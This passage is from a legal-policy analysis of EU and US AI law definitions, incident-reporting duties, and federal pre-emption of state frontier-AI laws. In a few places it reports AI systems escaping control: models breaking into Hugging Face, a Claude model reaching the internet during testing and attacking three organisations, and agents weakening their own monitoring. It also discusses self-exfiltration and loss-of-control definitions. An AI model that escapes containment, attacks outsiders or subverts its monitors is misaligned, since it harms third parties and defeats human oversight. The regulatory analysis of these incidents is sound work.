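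The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems, not models. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to report these incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies the definition to models and sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

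The code of practice also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of its developer's control. A signatory whose weights are stolen must therefore tell the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, even if nobody is injured. None of the American state laws requires a report in that case. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that the theft is not a serious incident, because the Act's list of such incidents does not mention security breaches.

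### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 but did not change the definitions of a general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk. It changed only "safety component" in the Act's list of definitions and added two terms for smaller companies. Article 51, Annex XIII and the duties of providers of models with systemic risk also stayed the same.

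One amendment removed the Commission's power to make the code of practice binding on every provider through an implementing act, a type of executive regulation. The Commission still assesses whether the code is adequate.

Parliament and the Council also left the research exclusion unchanged. They took their final positions in June, before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

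### Models that escape before release

Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the AI Office had found the documents they voluntarily supplied insufficient. The AI Office's formal requests for information covered outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

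Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these escapes. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act contains this exclusion twice, in the definition of a general-purpose model and in Article 2(8), on the law's scope.

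An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. The exclusion ends when a provider places the model on the market, which means supplying it "for distribution or use", and a company that an agent breaks into has not been supplied with the model.

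The Act defines testing "in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act's scope, as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's escape onto the internet does not fit that definition, even though it happens in the real world.

The Commission has better arguments, depending on the facts:

- **The model was already on sale.** Under the guidelines, a provider's later versions are the same model as the one it released. If the agent ran on an updated version of a released model, the exclusion should not apply. If it ran on a model from a new main training run, it may.
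- **The company also used the model for ordinary work.** *Recital 97* describes the exclusion as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. An earlier sentence of the recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some purely internal uses, but the recital adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to their duties. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but can't override its articles.
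- **The company released the model later.** From then on it had to assess the model's risks, and an escape during testing would be important evidence. The Commission could ask whether the assessment took the escape seriously without treating the testing itself as a violation.

The guidelines also weaken the lawyers' position by starting a model's lifecycle, and sometimes the duty to notify, before training ends. Requiring notice of an unfinished model makes little sense if the Act does not apply to the model until its release. Still, notifying an authority is a much smaller duty than containing an agent. Scannell's reading follows the definition more closely, and it is probably right for a wholly new model that is being tested.

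The inquiries had not become formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open proceedings in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

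The companies can't decline to answer while the legal dispute continues. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine. Rules in force since 10 August 2026, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, set out how the Commission must handle cases that could lead to fines, including the company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. If the Commission fines either company for an escape during testing, the company can ask the EU's courts to decide how far the research exclusion extends.

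## Definitions in federal drafts: advanced AI systems and pre-emption

Some definitions in congressional AI bills determine which developers owe a duty, as definitions in the state laws do. Others determine which state laws the federal law would displace, or pre-empt. A state can't enforce a pre-empted law, so a federal clause could end a developer's duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 without amending them.

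### Two Senate proposals for testing models

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of advanced models to prevent biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, calls it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The intended-use category would have included a very large model trained only on protein data, which SB 53 probably leaves out.

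The senators turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. According to FedScoop, a new office in the Commerce Department would have written a "take-home test" for developers to check their own systems for "extreme risks". The bill would also have prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's summary, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

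Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would regulate any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition has no revenue test and doesn't require the system to be general-purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

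Before deploying such a system, a developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. It would have to hand over material on request, possibly including code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025). A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the system, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) puts the fine at a minimum of $1 million a day. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The federal bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in the tests.

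The testers would look for signs of an "adverse AI incident". The list of these incidents in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) includes a "loss-of-control scenario", a risk that an adversary will use the system as a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties". The list sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

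The bill defines loss of control very broadly, covering any system that deviates from its designers' rules, operates beyond its intended scope, alters its safety constraints without permission or subverts oversight. OpenAI's agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 would easily meet this definition, whether or not they lied about it. So would a customer-service chatbot that offers a refund its rules forbid. Such breadth does little harm when the definition is used only to decide what testers study, but it would be unworkable as a trigger for incident reports.

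### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology.

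California was still considering SB 53, and New York the RAISE Act. Both bills singled out AI developers for new duties, so neither would have qualified for an exception. The states could have passed the bills but could not have enforced them until 2035.

The Senate's rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. His first version appeared to put a $42 billion programme at risk, and a later one applied the condition to $500 million of new money. The definition of the forbidden laws stayed nearly the same, but a state could now keep such laws by refusing the grant.

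Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz on 29 June. It cut the period to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as child safety, deceptive practices and a person's likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The exemption would not have covered SB 53 or the RAISE Act if California or New York had taken the money. SB 53's ban on false statements resembles a law on deceptive practices, but it applies only to frontier developers and so is not a general law.

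Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Most opponents had wanted it removed rather than reworded. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't pre-empt a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order also called for a pre-emption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres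 and government purchasing.

Blackburn returned in March 2026 with a draft that her office said would put the order into law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes her call for "one federal rulebook for AI". House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS bill to protect the states' power to legislate.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

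Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 that combined federal duties with pre-emption of state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long.

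The two sponsors rewrote it as the 74-page *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Its definitions closely follow those in the state laws, with several important changes.

| | Enacted state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
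| Higher tier | None | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | The same |
| A person attacks a hospital network with a model's expert help; 60 die | Not a catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk, if the code is a "cyber weapon" |
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours |

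The spending test brings the definition closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to define frontier companies by their research budgets. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI development has only basic duties under the state laws, but it is a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million a year is a large developer under the state laws but not under the federal bill, because it spends only $750 million in three years. The revenue condition still exempts a laboratory that sells nothing, however much it spends.

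The June draft had also set a revenue threshold for the lowest tier, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. The July bill dropped that threshold, so any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model and report incidents.

#### Cyber weapons and stolen weights

The FRONTIER Act covers most of the cases involving human hackers that the state laws leave out. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons category and requires only that the model's assistance be "not publicly available".

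The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". Code written to disable hospital equipment surely qualifies, but a list of unknown flaws in the hospital's software may not. Trahan's account of her motives makes Mythos a plausible reason for the addition, though it doesn't show who wrote it.

The bill also removes most of the injury requirements that California's drafters added in September 2025. Unauthorised access to weights is reportable whether or not anyone is hurt, as is loss of control, which the bill does not define. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably be reportable if OpenAI had lost control of the agent and the model was above the threshold. An employee's accidental access to weights, the Business Software Alliance's example, would again be reportable.

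#### A new standard of safety

The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the assessor would judge whether a company's plan is good enough. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

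This is stricter than SB 53, which lets a company set its own limits, but it can be looser than reasonable care. In the earlier example, a careful developer would install the $8 million filter because the unfiltered model does an expected $25 million of harm a year. But if one of the largest developers expects the model to produce $1 billion of benefits a year, the benefits are forty times the expected harm. The assessor could then find the mitigation acceptable without the filter, because the definition compares a model's total benefits with its total risk and doesn't require the assessor to consider whether a cheap precaution would reduce that risk.

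The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk that exists today is arguably "present" even if the harm might be years away, and on that reading the word "imminent" adds nothing. A court would probably try to give "imminent" some effect, but "a catastrophic risk likely to cause harm within days or weeks" would have been clearer.

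Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an emergency order also covers fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This revives SB 1047's idea of a derivative and New York's abandoned distillation rule, but sets no minimum cost. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model and was acting independently of them could keep using it.

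#### A threshold that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce could change the bill's thresholds by regulation, but only to "increase" them. The bill also requires the official to set them so that the definitions cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. If models below 10^26 operations came to present that risk, the official could not cover them without lowering the threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

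The official must consider better algorithms when deciding whether to raise the compute threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. This already matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

### Narrowing the pre-emption clause

For three years, the June draft would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. The wording allowed both readings because a law like SB 53 requires a company to write and publish safety procedures, which may influence how the company develops a model but does not directly specify how to do so.

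The consumer group Public Knowledge objected to the breadth of the clause. In a statement from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors credit the group's feedback for their decision to limit pre-emption to catastrophic-risk matters, though the office had an interest in showing that it had listened. The group now backs the bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, had complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July clause addresses her concern about child safety and consumer protection but keeps the federal ceiling for frontier safety.

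The draft bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so California's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force.

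| Text | State laws displaced | Duration | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI models or systems | Ten years | Displaced |
| Cruz's rewrite, June 2025 | Nearly the same | Ten years | Displaced if the state took the money |
| Blackburn and Cruz, June 2025 | The same, with more exceptions | Five years | Displaced if the state took the money |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Disputed |
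| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obligations in the three named areas | No end date | Mostly displaced, on the sponsors' reading |

The rewrite therefore wasn't purely a concession to the states, because the sponsors gave up subjects but removed the three-year limit.

A wider definition of catastrophic risk in this bill would also give developers more federal duties but let states regulate fewer subjects. The definition covers only risks from a *frontier model*, so California could argue that the state may still regulate catastrophic risks from smaller models. A developer would answer that the pre-emption clause uses the term "AI model". The developer has the better argument on incident reports, because that part of the clause includes "safety or security incidents" without requiring a catastrophic risk. California might then be unable to require incident reports about most of the Claude models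 of 2026, even though the federal bill would not require those reports either.

### Illinois's audit duty under two clauses

The company above earns $600 million a year and has spent $750 million on AI development in three years. It has trained a frontier model, so from 2028 Illinois requires it to hire an independent auditor every year.

Under the House's 2025 clause, a court would first ask whether the audit requirement regulates AI models or systems. Illinois could argue that the requirement regulates a company's procedures instead, but this argument is weak because a company must be audited only because of its model, and the auditor checks how the company manages the model's risks. The clause's exceptions would not protect the requirement, because it doesn't remove an obstacle to AI and applies only to AI developers. Illinois therefore could not have enforced it until July 2035.

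The FRONTIER Act's clause explicitly covers audits by outsiders, but it is less clear which obligations count as "new". Illinois could argue that an obligation it enacted in July 2026 isn't new if Congress acts later. A company challenging the obligation would reply that the clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such requirements, and that a ban on enforcement makes most sense for laws already passed. It would also cite the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

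The company would probably win, but a sponsor's summary doesn't determine what the statute means. Deleting "new" would remove most of the doubt. If the drafters instead meant to leave existing laws in force, they could limit the clause to laws enacted after the federal one.

If the company wins, it will not have to be audited, because the federal bill requires an annual audit very like Illinois's only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years. A company with the same revenue and $1.2 billion of spending would face the federal audit instead of the state one. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, said that the framework would "elevate" leading state laws to national standards, but for the first company it would remove Illinois's audit requirement.

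### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and a member must reintroduce it.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill was still in committee in June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. The June draft and Blackburn's draft were discussion texts.

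The Senate had been working on a bill closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the bill, developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

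The proposal would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", according to Stan. If the senators put that description into the statute, coverage would depend on what a model can do, as it partly did in the first drafts of SB 1047. They would then have to decide who measures a model's capabilities. They had published no text by mid-September. Cruz and Thune will lose their posts as committee chair and majority leader when the Democrats take over.

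On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for another AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will control which bills reach a vote in 2027, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. His administration wants a single national law, so pre-emption will probably remain part of the bargain.
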